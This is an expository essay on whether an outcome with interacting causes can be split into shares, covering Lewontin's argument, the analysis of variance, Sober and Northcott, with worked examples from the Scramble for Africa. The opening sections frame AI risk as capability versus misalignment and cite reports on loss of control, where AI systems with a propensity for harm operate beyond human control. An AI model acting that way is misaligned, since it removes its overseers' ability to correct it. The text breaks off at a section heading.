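# Whether an outcome can be divided into shares due to capability and to motive when the two interact

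## The question and the terms it needs

When two causes produce an outcome together, people often ask how much of it was due to each. How much of the Scramble for Africa, the rapid partition of the continent among European powers in the late nineteenth century, was due to technology, and how much to motive? Is AI risk (the danger that artificial intelligence will do serious harm) due mainly to what AI systems can do, or to their misalignment, meaning roughly that they act in ways their developers did not intend? In both cases, the question is how much of the outcome is due to what makes an agent able to act and how much to what moves it to act.

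In 1974 the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that an outcome cannot be divided into shares due to each cause when the causes interact. Other writers have replied to him, and some have proposed rules for dividing the credit anyway. Judging these arguments and rules requires knowing what "how much was due to" means, since the phrase can mean several different things.

### The Scramble in brief

In the 1870s Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa, nearly all of it close to the coast. By 1914 they controlled everything except Ethiopia and Liberia. Bolt (2016), in *The Partitioning of Africa*, dates the partition to roughly 1880–1914 and counts more than 50 colonies at the end of it. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018), in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble*, find that most of the land changed hands between 1884 and 1898. Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Italy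 and Spain all took territory. King Leopold II of Belgium also took territory, but for himself, because the Belgian state did not want colonies. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 the powers agreed that a state could keep its rivals out of a territory by bringing it under effective control, whether by treaty with African rulers or by force. Ethiopia stayed independent by defeating an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

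Several technologies made this possible. Before quinine, according to Bolt, between 250 and 500 of every 1,000 Europeans who travelled to tropical Africa died, mostly of malaria. Quinine, a drug from the bark of the South American cinchona tree, came into use against malaria from the 1840s and substantially reduced the deaths. In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick (2010) describes steam-powered gunboats entering shallow waters that had been closed to sailing ships, and also counts the telegraph among the key inventions. On the Congo, steamboats gave Leopold's agent Henry Morton Stanley part of his advantage over his French rival Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza. In *On the causes of the partition of Central Africa, 1875-85*, Foeken (1995) reports that Leopold's organisation took control of the upper river, and of almost the whole basin linking it to the Atlantic, in less than 18 months.

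A breech-loading rifle takes its cartridge at the rear of the barrel instead of the muzzle, so a soldier can reload quickly and while lying down. The Maxim gun, a machine gun light enough to take on campaign, fired even faster. Many African states had firearms too, some in large numbers, but Bolt notes that most were old and heavy and that few were machine guns.

Historians have proposed many motives for the partition, and Foeken alone reviews 13 theories. The economic motives include the search for raw materials, markets for manufactured goods and places to invest spare capital. Historians usually explain Britain's seizure of Egypt in 1882 as strategic, because it protected the Suez Canal and the route to India. France, having lost territory to Germany in Europe, looked for compensation in Africa. The German chancellor, Bismarck, wanted to win an election. Missionaries who feared expulsion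 from the kingdom of Buganda, in present-day Uganda, pressed a reluctant British government to annex it. Bored officers at remote outposts sometimes conquered their neighbours without waiting for orders.

African politics also mattered. The Buganda elite, for example, helped the British subdue rival kingdoms and received a favoured position in return. In *Africa's revolutionary nineteenth century and the idea of the 'scramble'*, Reid treats the partition as part of a transformation that Africans were already driving. A question about European technology and motive simplifies this history by leaving out African politics, as if African rulers would have done the same whatever the Europeans brought or wanted.

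### Capability, motive and misalignment

Capability is what an agent is able to do. A colonial power's capability is its technical and military means, and Bolt would add a competent bureaucracy, as a kind of technology of government. Motive is what moves an agent to use its capability in a given way. Bolt lists racism among the factors that enabled expansion, but racism, as a belief that one is entitled to rule other people, is a motive in this sense, even though it also helped to justify the conquest afterwards.

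For an AI system, capability is what the system can do when it tries. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly defines it as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions. The counterpart of motive is misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims, or tends to behave in ways, that its developers did not intend. The definition includes behaviour so that a system can be called misaligned without settling whether it has aims. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition of alignment refers to an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. In practice, researchers work on behaviour.

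Propensity, the measurable side of misalignment, is how readily an AI system behaves in a given way when it is able to. It can differ between systems with the same capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system chooses the chance of $500 and a timid one chooses the certain $10. Both do worse on average than a system that chooses the chance of $30, though all three might be equally good at the arithmetic. The paper's experiments covered risk aversion and three other propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. If capability and propensity could never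 vary independently, there would be no point in asking about them separately.

### Naming, ranking and dividing

Someone who asks about the causes of an outcome may only want them named, in which case a list that doesn't say how much each cause contributed is a complete answer. Headrick gives such a list when he writes that events require motives, opportunities and means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar one for loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives a third such list, which also includes the people who might misuse a system and treats capabilities as sources of risk that become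 risks only in combination with other things.

Ranking causes means judging which mattered more. Northcott's *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (2012) opens with everyday examples, such as what the main cause of the American Civil War was, and whether the attack or the defence was more responsible for a football team's victory. Answering such questions requires a standard of importance, and more than one is available. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons*, a study of how courts might apportion responsibility for harm, finds multiple meanings in the statement that A was a more important cause of C than B was. Two historians could therefore agree on every fact about the Scramble and still disagree about its "main" cause.

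Dividing an outcome among its causes means crediting each cause with a share of it, and the shares must add up to the whole. If technology's share of the Scramble was 40%, and motive was the only other cause, then motive's share was 60%. In *Weighted Explanations in History* (2008), Northcott develops a measure on which several causes can each be responsible for most of the same effect. That may be a good measure of importance, but it cannot be a measure of shares, because two portions of one whole cannot both exceed half of it.

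If we know each cause's share of an outcome, we can rank the causes, and ranking them requires a list of them. But a list isn't enough to produce a ranking, nor is a ranking enough to produce shares, and it is easy to infer one from the other without noticing. In the question about AI, "main driver" refers to a ranking, but many people will read it as "more than half", which is a claim about shares.

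Some effects can be divided among their causes. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, points out that classical physics can settle whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Philosophers still dispute whether causation in general comes in amounts. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) used their own paper as the example, asking in its title how much each of its five authors causally contributed to writing it. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, answer philosophers who deny that the causes of a particular event have degrees. They draw on a large body of psychological research to argue that people do think of causes in degrees, and they argue that science benefits from this. They may well be right, but causes could have degrees, as pain does, without having shares that add up to 100%.

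### Four numbers

A small table shows the difficulty exactly. In this example, a colonial power might annex any of 100 territories. Its technology is either old or new, and its motive is either weak or strong. Each cell gives the number of territories the power annexes with that combination of technology and motive. The figures are fictitious round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Weak motive | Strong motive |
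|---|---|---|
| **Old technology** | 0 | 20 |
| **New technology** | 10 | 90 |

With old technology and a weak motive to acquire colonies, the power annexes no territories. With quinine, steamboats and machine guns but the same weak motive, it annexes 10. With a strong motive but the old technology, it annexes 20. With both the new technology and the strong motive, it annexes 90. In the AI question, capability corresponds to technology, misalignment to motive, and some count of serious harms to the number of territories annexed.

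Each of these comparisons needs a contrast, which is the alternative level of a cause, or the alternative outcome, with which the actual one is compared. The comparisons here set new technology against old, a strong motive against a weak one, and 90 annexations against none. Other contrasts would give different numbers. For example, "old technology" could mean the equipment of 1830, before quinine was in regular use, or that of 1870, when Europeans had quinine but no Maxim gun. The effect of "technology" could be much larger with the 1830 contrast than with the 1870 one, even though the events in Africa would be the same.

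Causes are additive when their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. In the table, the separate effects are 10 territories for new technology and 20 for strong motive. If the power had annexed 30 territories with both, a third of the outcome would be due to technology and two thirds to motive. But it annexed 90, which leaves 60 territories that neither cause produces alone.

The surplus is the mark of interaction, which means that the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. New technology adds 10 territories when the motive is weak and 70 when it is strong. Medical researchers meet the same pattern when they test two treatments at once, giving some patients both, some only one and some neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the standard formula for interaction on an additive scale: take the result with both treatments, subtract the result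 with each one alone, and add back the result with neither. For the table that is

90 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 60

A result of zero would mean that the causes were additive. The formula treats the two causes alike. A strong motive raises the effect of new technology by 60, from 10 to 70, and new technology raises the effect of a strong motive by 60, from 20 to 80. Calculating the surplus therefore does not show how much of it belongs to each cause.

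Researchers sometimes measure interaction by ratios instead, and ask whether the joint effect is the product of the separate ones. Ratios can't be used here because their base would be the number of annexations with neither cause, which is 0. Shares also have to add up, so sums are the natural scale for calculating them. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism, and the 60 is likewise compatible with many explanations of how guns and ambition combined.

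How the interaction is assigned matters because it accounts for 60 of the 90 territories the power annexed. Technology's share is 70 territories if the whole interaction is credited to technology, and 10 if it is all credited to motive. Without the new weapons, those 60 territories would have stayed free, however badly the Europeans wanted them. Without the ambition, the weapons would have gone unused. Both claims are true of the same 60 territories, so neither settles which cause should get the credit.

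## Lewontin's argument against dividing an outcome among interacting causes

Lewontin's argument came out of a dispute about intelligence tests. In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that the gap in average IQ scores between black and white Americans was largely genetic. His reason was that IQ had a high heritability, which he put at about 80%. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences among its members.

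*Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) recounts Lewontin's first reply to Jensen, from 1970, which used an example from plants. Two populations are each so inbred that all the plants within them are genetically identical, but the populations differ genetically from each other. If both grow in the same mixture of conditions, the heritability of height within each population is zero, because only the environment varies there. Yet the difference in average height between the populations is entirely genetic. Conversely, heritability can be 100% within each population while the difference between their averages is entirely environmental. Jensen's inference from variation within groups to a difference between groups therefore fails.

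Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a paper that first appeared in 1974, took on a more general mistake. Many people, including some geneticists, thought that a trait's heritability showed how far treatment or a change of surroundings could alter it. If that were so, Lewontin pointed out, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable, and they are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* suggests reading the paper as an informal account of what population geneticists already accepted, and traces similar arguments back to 1933. Lewontin's version is the one that philosophers took up. It has four steps:

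1. When causes interact, nobody can say how much of a single outcome each one produced.
2. Scientists usually get around this by asking about differences within a population instead.
3. The answers depend on how common each level of each cause is in that population, so they do not describe how the causes work.
4. Additive causes are an exception, but nobody is entitled to assume that causes are additive.

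### Alternative causes and joint causes

A doctor may need to know whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common genes acting with the environment. A historian may ask whether a soldier on the Congo died of malaria or of a wound. In both cases the explanations are alternatives, and evidence could in principle settle which is right. Asking how much each cause contributed when all of them were at work is a different problem. Everyone's height, for example, comes from both genes and environment, so people can't be sorted into those whose height is genetic and those whose height is environmental. Lewontin thought the old quarrel over nature and nurture arose because people confused these two problems. Anyone who asks whether guns or greed caused the Scramble risks the same confusion.

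Lewontin used the example of building a wall to show when an outcome can be divided among causes that act together. Suppose two men lay bricks, one laying 600 and the other 400. We can fairly say that the first man built 60% of the wall, because each man's bricks would have been there without the other man. Now suppose that one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Neither man alone would have built any of the wall, so the bricklayer's share isn't 85% even if brick makes up 85% of the wall's volume and mortar makes up the rest.

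A plant needs water to grow, and fertilizer makes it grow more, but no particular part of the stem comes from the water. Lewontin thought it equally absurd to attribute some inches of a man's height to genes and the rest to environment. He concluded that it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities to the causes of an individual event if those causes interact. The 90 annexations in the four-number table fall between the two wall examples, since 60 of them needed both causes and the other 30 did not.

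This first step is the least disputed part of the argument. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, defends heritability against Lewontin but agrees that it makes no sense to divide a person's weight of 70 kg into 50 kg from genes and 20 kg from environment. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (ANOVA is analysis of variance), is an exception. He thinks we can say how far a fertilizer or a breed was responsible for one plant's height, provided we name the alternative we are comparing it with. But he adds that if the alternatives are no genes and no environment, genes and environment are each responsible for the plant's entire height, so these amounts are not shares.

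### What the analysis of variance measures

Scientists who want a number usually change the question. Instead of asking how much of one person's height comes from genes, they ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with genetic differences. The standard method is the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in an outcome among the factors that vary. Lewontin wrote its model for genes and environment like this:

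Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's measurement, such as height, and μ is the average for the whole population. G is the average for everyone with that individual's genotype, or genetic make-up, so G − μ is how far people with that genotype differ on average from the population. E is the average for everyone in the same environment, and E − μ is the corresponding difference. GE, the interaction, is what remains of the average difference for people with this genotype in this environment after subtracting G − μ and E − μ. The last term, e, covers whatever is peculiar to the individual, such as measurement error or an accident of development.

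The equation is true by definition, because GE and e are whatever makes the two sides equal, so it cannot be evidence about how genes or environments work. Every term is also in units of the outcome, so a small E − μ could mean that environments hardly differ, or that they differ a great deal and the trait doesn't respond to them. Someone deciding whether to change the environment needs to know which of these is true.

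Using the method on the four-number table requires a population, so imagine 100 colonial powers, each with its own 100 territories to annex and each behaving as the table says. Put 25 of them in each cell. The average power annexes 30 territories. Those with new technology average 50, and those with a strong motive average 55. For a power that has both, and annexes 90, the model gives

90 − 30 = (50 − 30) + (55 − 30) + 15

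or 60 = 20 + 25 + 15. There is no e, because all the powers in a cell behave identically. The interaction term is 15, instead of the surplus of 60 calculated earlier, because the model starts from the average power and the surplus starts from a power with neither cause.

The terms in this equation don't divide the credit for the power's annexations, because they depend on what the other powers are like. Suppose that 90 of the 100 powers have a strong motive, and that half of the powers at each level of motive have new technology. The average rises to 50, and the equation for the same power becomes 40 = 32 + 5 + 3. Technology now seems to matter about six times as much as motive, whereas before it seemed to matter slightly less, even though the power has the same guns and ambition and still annexes 90 territories.

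To get percentages for the whole population, a statistician squares the differences and averages the squares over all the powers. The average squared difference from the mean is the variance. With 25 powers in each cell, technology accounts for 20² = 400, motive for 25² = 625 and interaction for 15² = 225, for a total of 1,250. Dividing each by the total gives 32%, 50% and 18%. Geneticists calculate heritability in the same way, by dividing the genetic variance by the total, but they need another term when genes and environments vary together, as happens when genes affect the surroundings people end up in.

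The percentages change with the mix of powers:

| Mix of powers | Technology | Motive | Interaction | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally common | 32% | 50% | 18% | 1,250 |
| 90% have a strong motive | 77% | 17% | 6% | 1,330 |
| 90% have new technology | 9% | 86% | 5% | 1,594 |

In the last two rows the other cause is evenly split. A cause that nearly every power shares accounts for little of the difference between them, and if every power had a strong motive, motive would account for none of it. Yet for a power with new technology, a strong motive adds 80 territories in every row. For this reason, Lewontin called the analysis "local", meaning that it describes one population at one time. He also called its apparent separation of causes an illusion, because the variance credited to one cause depends on how common the levels of the other are. In the example,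 the variance due to technology rises from 400 to 1,024 when only the mix of motives changes.

Jensen, among others, had explained the genetic variance as the amount that would remain if everyone had the same environment. Lewontin showed that this is wrong when causes interact. In the evenly mixed population, technology accounts for 400 of the total variance of 1,250, so by that account 850 should remain if every power had the same technology. But if they all have new technology, half annex 10 territories and half annex 90, and the variance rises to 1,600. If they all have old technology, half annex none and half annex 20, and it falls to 100. The figure of 850 is the average of these two results. To predict the variance, we need to know which technology everyone will get and what it does at each level of motive.

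### The norm of reaction

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, which is the table or curve of outcomes for every combination of the causes. The four-number table is a small example. Anyone who has it and knows how common each combination is can calculate all the percentages above, but can't recover the four numbers from the percentages.

A norm of reaction is usually a graph with an environmental factor such as temperature along the bottom and one line for each genotype. If the lines are parallel, the effects of genes and environment are additive. In one of Lewontin's invented examples, the lines cross. Two genotypes both do better as the temperature rises, but one improves faster. It is behind in the cold and ahead in the warmth, and the two are equal on average across the whole range. If most of the population lives in the cold, the analysis of variance will show a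 strong effect of genotype and almost no interaction, even though over the whole range genotype has no average effect and the interaction is strong.

In the four-number table, new technology always helps the power that has it and only the amount varies, so the lines do not cross. When lines do cross, which genotype is better depends on the environment.

Lewontin also described traits that hardly respond to genes or environment under the conditions a species usually meets, but respond strongly to both outside those conditions. A study limited to the usual conditions would miss this sensitivity.

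Lewontin's real data came from fruit flies. In 1944 Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky reported how well larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Each strain carried two identical copies of a chromosome from a wild population. A few strains survived poorly at every temperature. Most did better at some temperatures than at others, but the size of the effect differed between strains, so many of the lines plotting survival against temperature crossed. Lewontin cited similar results for plants. Eight years after his paper, according to Shen and Feldman, he and his student Anand Gupta published an experiment on bristle number in fruit flies, in which the effect of temperature again differed between strains.

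As Lewontin admitted, nobody can measure a norm of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many different environments. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, remarks that graphs of these norms work far better for hypothetical plants than for actual people. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, shares Lewontin's doubts about heritability but thinks his graphs make the alternative look too easy. A researcher who finds that crops grow differently in different places still has to discover which features of those places matter, and anyone who plots growth against temperature is assuming that this work is done. Historians are in a worse position than researchers who study crops or human traits. They can't rerun the 1880s with older rifles, so they observe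 one cell of the table and have to estimate the others.

This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't justify relying on the percentages, because if we don't know the norm of reaction, we don't know whether a percentage from one population will hold in another.

### How people come to assume additivity

Lewontin allowed that the analysis of variance can reveal real causal relations when causes are additive, because each cause then has the same effect whatever the level of the other. Sober also uses additivity as the test for single cases, as the next section explains. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) reconstructs Lewontin's main argument as follows. The analysis of variance measures the strength of genetic causes only if the causes are additive, and additivity is rare, so the analysis rarely measures the strength of genetic causes.

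Additivity helps less than this suggests, because it makes the effects constant but not the percentages of variance. Suppose the power with both causes had annexed 30 territories instead of 90, so that technology always added 10 and motive always added 20. In an evenly mixed population, technology would account for 20% of the variance and motive for 80%. If 90% of the powers had a strong motive instead of half, technology would account for 41%. Neither figure matches the third of the 30 annexations that technology added.

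Northcott makes a related point with an invented farm, where fertilizer and breed have additive effects on plant height. Fertilizer accounts for more than 97% of the variation. The farmer can either use a slightly better mix of fertilizers, which would add 3 units to the average height, or switch every plant to the best breed, which would add 5. Switching breeds is the better choice, even though breed accounts for less than 3% of the variation, because the choice depends on how much height each available change would add.

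Constant effects would still be useful, and Lewontin identified four ways in which people come to assume them. Some people assume them because an additive model is the simplest. They expect each cause's own effect to explain most of what happens, and interactions to be minor corrections. Lewontin considered this a prejudice. He argued that a system may show large separate effects early in a process of change, but that these disappear and interactions come to dominate as it approaches equilibrium. Additive genetic variance disappears in this way under natural selection.

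A more careful defence of additivity is that it is a good first approximation. Mathematicians often replace a complicated curve with a straight line that fits it closely near one point. Lewontin replied that such a line is only reliable near that point, so on this defence the result holds only locally. The four-number table shows how quickly the approximation can fail. Suppose that technology (t) and motive (m) could each vary continuously from 0 to 1. The formula 10t + 20m + 60tm matches all four cells. When both are 0.1, the power annexes 3.6 territories, and an additive model that leaves out the last term predicts 3. When both are 1, it annexes 90, and the additive model predicts 30.

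Other researchers test for interaction, find little, and conclude they can ignore it. Lewontin thought this partly circular, because a study of one population over a narrow range of environments usually underestimates the interaction over the full range. In the colonial example, interaction accounts for 18% of the variance in the evenly mixed population but 5% when 90% of the powers have new technology. A researcher who saw only the second population might well dismiss the interaction as minor, though the surplus from combining the two causes is 60 in both populations.

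Finally, Lewontin accused some writers of assuming additivity because it suited them. His example was a graph in which Jensen had drawn how IQ might respond to richer environments. The lines were nearly parallel, with the superior genotypes ahead in every environment and the gaps widening as conditions improved. If the graph were right, spending more on schools would never even out the differences between children. Lewontin said there was no evidence whatever for the graph. He was right that a hypothetical graph cannot support a policy, but additivity could still be true even if some writers assumed it for convenience.

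How often causes are additive is a question of fact, and studies of fruit flies and plants do not settle it for human behaviour. The philosopher Neven Sesardic, who has defended heritability since the 1990s, thinks additivity is not so rare. Oftedal finds that he offers little evidence for this and mostly cites authors who say that interactions in human behaviour are hard to detect. But she thinks it is an open question whether the results for simple traits in plants and animals carry over to complex human traits.

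### When a local answer is enough

Lewontin ended by calling the analysis of variance useless for most purposes in human genetics, which went too far. As Freese says, an estimate about a population is meaningful as long as people recognise it for what it is. Someone who wanted to predict which of the 100 colonial powers would annex the most territory, in the population where 90% have a strong motive, should look first at the powers' technology. The figure of 77% would be useful to them even though it was true only of that population.

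Breeders use heritability in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula h² = R/S. S is how far the chosen parents' average differs from the population's, R is how far their offspring's average does, and h² is heritability due to additive genetic effects alone. If h² is 0.5 and a farmer breeds only from plants 10 cm taller than average, the next generation should be about 5 cm taller. Lewontin accepted this use, though he thought it had little importance for human beings, whose societies change much faster than their genes.

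His critics also object that a local result can still be about causes. Pressing a key moves the cursor on a computer screen only if the wiring and software are in order, but in normal circumstances we rightly say that pressing the key moved the cursor. Oftedal uses this example to explain the disagreement between Lewontin and Sesardic. Sesardic asks what the key does while the wiring stays as it is, and Lewontin asks what happens if someone changes the wiring. Oftedal thinks Sesardic's question is often the right one for research into the causes of cancer, because researchers want to find factors worth studying further. Lewontin's question is the right one for a decision about schools, because the purpose of the decision is to change the environment.

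Egeland adds that much of science would fail if causal knowledge had to hold in every possible condition. For example, we know that a third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ without knowing all the steps in between. These are good replies to the claim that we can learn nothing about causes from the analysis of variance, but they do not show that the method can divide a single outcome. A historian who asks why one power took 90 territories will not find the answer in a comparison of 100 powers. Egeland does not think the equivalent question about one person's weight has an answer.

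The defenders' case is stronger when interactions are small. Egeland reports that few interactions between genes and environments in humans have been replicated, and that the real ones are usually too small to hide the separate effects. He also notes that studies have found high heritability for intelligence in several countries with different cultures, which suggests that the figure is less specific to one population and environment than Lewontin feared.

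Newer methods, which add up many tiny interactions across the whole genome, find more interaction. *LDER-GE estimates phenotypic variance component of gene–environment interactions in human complex traits* (2024) used data from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to test 217 pairings of an environmental factor with a trait, and found significant interaction in 34. *fastGxE* (2025) analysed 32 physical traits in the same database against 42 environmental factors, including diet, sleep and smoking. Interaction accounted for between 3% and 23% of a trait's variance. The average was 15%, about half the 30% due to the genes' own effects.

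That is too much to ignore, at least for physical traits, although the separate effects are still larger on average. Interaction can also account for a modest percentage of the variance even when the surplus is large. In the evenly mixed population of colonial powers, interaction accounts for only 18% of the variance, but two thirds of the annexations by a power with both causes depend on the combination.

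Recent research on lifespan shows how much the share attributed to genes can depend on the environment. Twin studies had estimated the heritability of lifespan at 20–25%, and some large studies of family trees at as little as 6%. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, used mathematical models and twin data to remove the effect of deaths from external causes, such as accidents and infections, and estimated heritability at about 50%. According to the journal's summary on EurekAlert!, a science news service, such deaths were common in the historical populations that the older studies relied on, and this diluted the measured effect of genes.

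Shenhar and colleagues regard the lower figures as distorted. Lewontin would more likely have said that the figures measure different things. The lower ones describe people who often died of infections or accidents, and the higher one describes an imaginary population in which nobody does. Someone looking for genes that slow ageing will want the higher figure, but it isn't the true genetic share of human lifespan.

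The share can also change as a population ages. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* (2026) followed the effect of 29 places in the genome on how long mice live. In males, the same 29 places accounted for about 40% of the variance at first, 30% among mice that had survived to 500 days, and 50% among the oldest survivors. Only the set of surviving mice was different.

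Geneticists have become much more confident that heritability reflects differences in DNA. For years they could not find enough genetic variants to account for the heritability that family studies implied. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2025) used the complete genome sequences of 347,630 people and found that, on average across 34 traits and diseases, the variants it examined accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from families. But Turkheimer argues in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that researchers can now analyse the variance in human behaviour but still cannot analyse its causes, because they know almost nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in what people do.

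## What a cause contributed and what difference it made

We can divide Lewontin's wall between its two bricklayers by counting the bricks each man laid. But we cannot tell from the count how many fewer bricks the wall would have had if one of them had stayed at home. Suppose the men lay 600 and 400 bricks in a day, as in the earlier example, but get in each other's way. Alone, the faster man would have laid 700 and the slower man 500. The faster man contributed 600 of the 1,000 bricks. Without him the wall would have had 500, so his coming to work made a difference of only 500.

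In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes how much a cause contributed to an outcome from how much difference it made. People use "how much was due to" for both. To say how much each cause contributed, we need a common unit that each cause supplies some amount of, such as bricks. To say how much difference a cause made, we need a contrast, such as the man's staying at home.

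### Contributions and the common unit

In Sober's example of the particle, we can measure what gravity and electricity each contribute. Suppose both pull the particle in the same direction, and gravity alone would accelerate it at 6 metres per second per second and electricity alone at 4. The particle accelerates at 10, and gravity contributes 6 of that. Force is the common unit, because each supplies some of the total force on the particle. We can work this out from the particle's own mass, charge and surroundings, without asking what happens to any other particle. The percentages can look odd even here, because if electricity pulled the other way, the particle would accelerate at 2 and gravity's 6 would be 300% of the total.

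Height is different, as Lewontin said. Suppose Jane is 170 cm tall. There is no quantity of which her genes supplied part and her food the rest. Even a complete cell-by-cell account of her growth would not divide the centimetres into genetic and environmental ones.

Sober imagines a world in which a person's height could be divided into shares due to genes and environment. In that world, each sends "height particles" to the body, and height depends on how many arrive. If each particle added a centimetre, and Jane received 100 from her genes and 70 from her environment, her genes would have contributed 100 of her 170 cm. Such a world is logically possible, but we cannot divide Jane's height in ours because genes and environment do not add separate amounts to growth.

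Sober's cannon shows that knowing the exact law does not help either. How far a cannonball flies depends on its speed as it leaves the muzzle and on the angle of the barrel. On level ground, ignoring air resistance, the range is

v² × sin(2θ) ÷ g

where v is the muzzle velocity, θ is the angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A ball fired at 100 metres per second and 45 degrees travels about 1,020 metres. At 15 degrees it travels half as far. The formula is a complete norm of reaction, since it gives the range for every combination of speed and angle. Yet it doesn't tell us how many of the 1,020 metres came from the speed and how many from the angle. Speed and angle have no common unit.

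Sober concludes that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reading a cause's contribution from a single case. Additivity does distinguish the two examples, because the particle's accelerations add up and the effects of speed and angle do not.

The two bricklayers show that effects don't have to be additive for an outcome to be divided into shares. The men affect each other's work, and the interaction is 1,000 − 700 − 500 + 0 = −200 bricks. But each brick still comes from one man, so we can count 600 from one and 400 from the other. We could also count height particles by source if a poor diet made the genes send fewer of them. Lewontin's claim that we can assign quantities to causes only if they are utterly independent is therefore too strict.

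Additivity isn't sufficient to divide an outcome into shares. Suppose that a good diet adds 8 cm to anyone's height, whatever their genes, and that Jane's genes add 5 cm compared with some others, whatever the diet. These effects are additive, but they account for only 13 of Jane's 170 cm. The remaining 157 cm are the height of someone with the other genes and a poor diet, who needed both genes and food to grow at all. Additivity also concerns every cell in a table, including combinations that never occurred, while a contribution happens in one actual case. An additive version of the four-number table would be easier to divide than Jane's height only because the power with old technology and a weak motive annexes nothing, so there is no remainder.

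Sober's condition, that causes must have a common unit in the way they produce their effects, has wide support. Some philosophers of biology, for instance, have complained that selection, mutation and migration lack a common unit for comparing their contributions to evolution. Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, argues that the condition is wrong. He thinks what matters is whether the causes are separable, meaning that at least one could have produced some of the effect without the other.

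In one of Northcott's examples, two causes can be measured in the same unit, but their effects can't be separated. Two bolts of lightning, one large and one small, strike a pool of chemicals at the same moment. Neither has enough energy to start a certain reaction, but together they do. Although the large bolt supplies more energy, Northcott says we have no reason to hold it more responsible for the reaction, because the reaction either happens or doesn't, and it needed both bolts.

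In his other example, the two causes have no obvious common unit, but their contributions can still be separated. A man calls his small dog on a windy heath, and as the dog starts to walk back, a gust blows it in the same direction. If the dog walks three metres and the wind carries it two, we can easily say that the call did more.

The lightning is a good objection. The large bolt may have supplied 70% of the energy, but it did not produce 70% of the reaction, because the reaction either happens or doesn't, and is not an amount of energy. A common unit lets us divide an outcome only if the outcome is an amount of that unit, as a wall is a number of bricks. The dog is less of a problem for Sober, who could reply that metres are the common unit. Northcott suspects that force may be a common unit only in this weak sense, since we may be able to measure it only through effects such as acceleration.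 Similarly, he thinks height particles would help only if each cause's particles had a distinguishable effect on the final height.

On either view, we can tell from a single case how much each cause contributed when we can trace each part of the outcome to one cause. We can do this for the bricklayers, the dog and the particle, but not for Jane, the cannon, or the 60 annexations in the four-number table that needed both technology and motive.

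### Differences and the contrast

To work out how much difference a cause made, we only need to know what would have happened otherwise. We don't need a common unit. But "otherwise" can mean many things, and Sober points out that the alternative used for comparison often comes from outside the case.

Sober makes the point by placing Jane in two populations. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone in the first population ate as well as Jane did, but most of them have different genes, and that Jane would have been 162 cm tall with those genes. Compared with them, her genes made a difference of 8 cm and her environment made none. In the second population, everyone has genes like Jane's but grew up hungry, and Jane would have been 158 cm tall on their diet. Now her environment makes a difference of 12 cm and her genes make none. Jane's own life is the same in both comparisons. Sober concludes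 that even if we can tell whether something was a cause by looking only at the case itself, we may have to look elsewhere to tell how large a cause it was.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that other people are only evidence here. We want to know how tall Jane would have been with a different diet, and the hungry population helps us estimate that. This reply is right once we have chosen which other diet to consider. But Sober's example is about that choice, and nothing in Jane's life determines whether we should compare her with the well-fed people or the hungry ones.

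In another of Sober's examples, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made the whole contribution to Moriarty's death, but no difference to whether he died. Sober thinks we are judging importance in two different ways, and says more generally that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility. Northcott thinks there is only one way, and that the answer depends on what we compare the shot with. Holmes's shot makes all the difference compared with nobody firing, and none compared with Watson firing instead.

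Northcott can treat the bricklayers in the same way. If we remove the faster man and let the slower one speed up, the difference is 500 bricks. If we remove the faster man but hold the slower one to the 400 bricks he actually laid, the difference is 600, which is the faster man's contribution. But we know to hold the slower man to 400 only because we have already counted his bricks. Nobody can count what Jane's genes or the cannon's angle contributed, so no choice of contrast will turn a difference into a contribution in those cases. Sober's distinction between contributions and differences therefore still holds, although Northcott is right that the question about differences always has the same form.

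### Northcott's formula for causal strength

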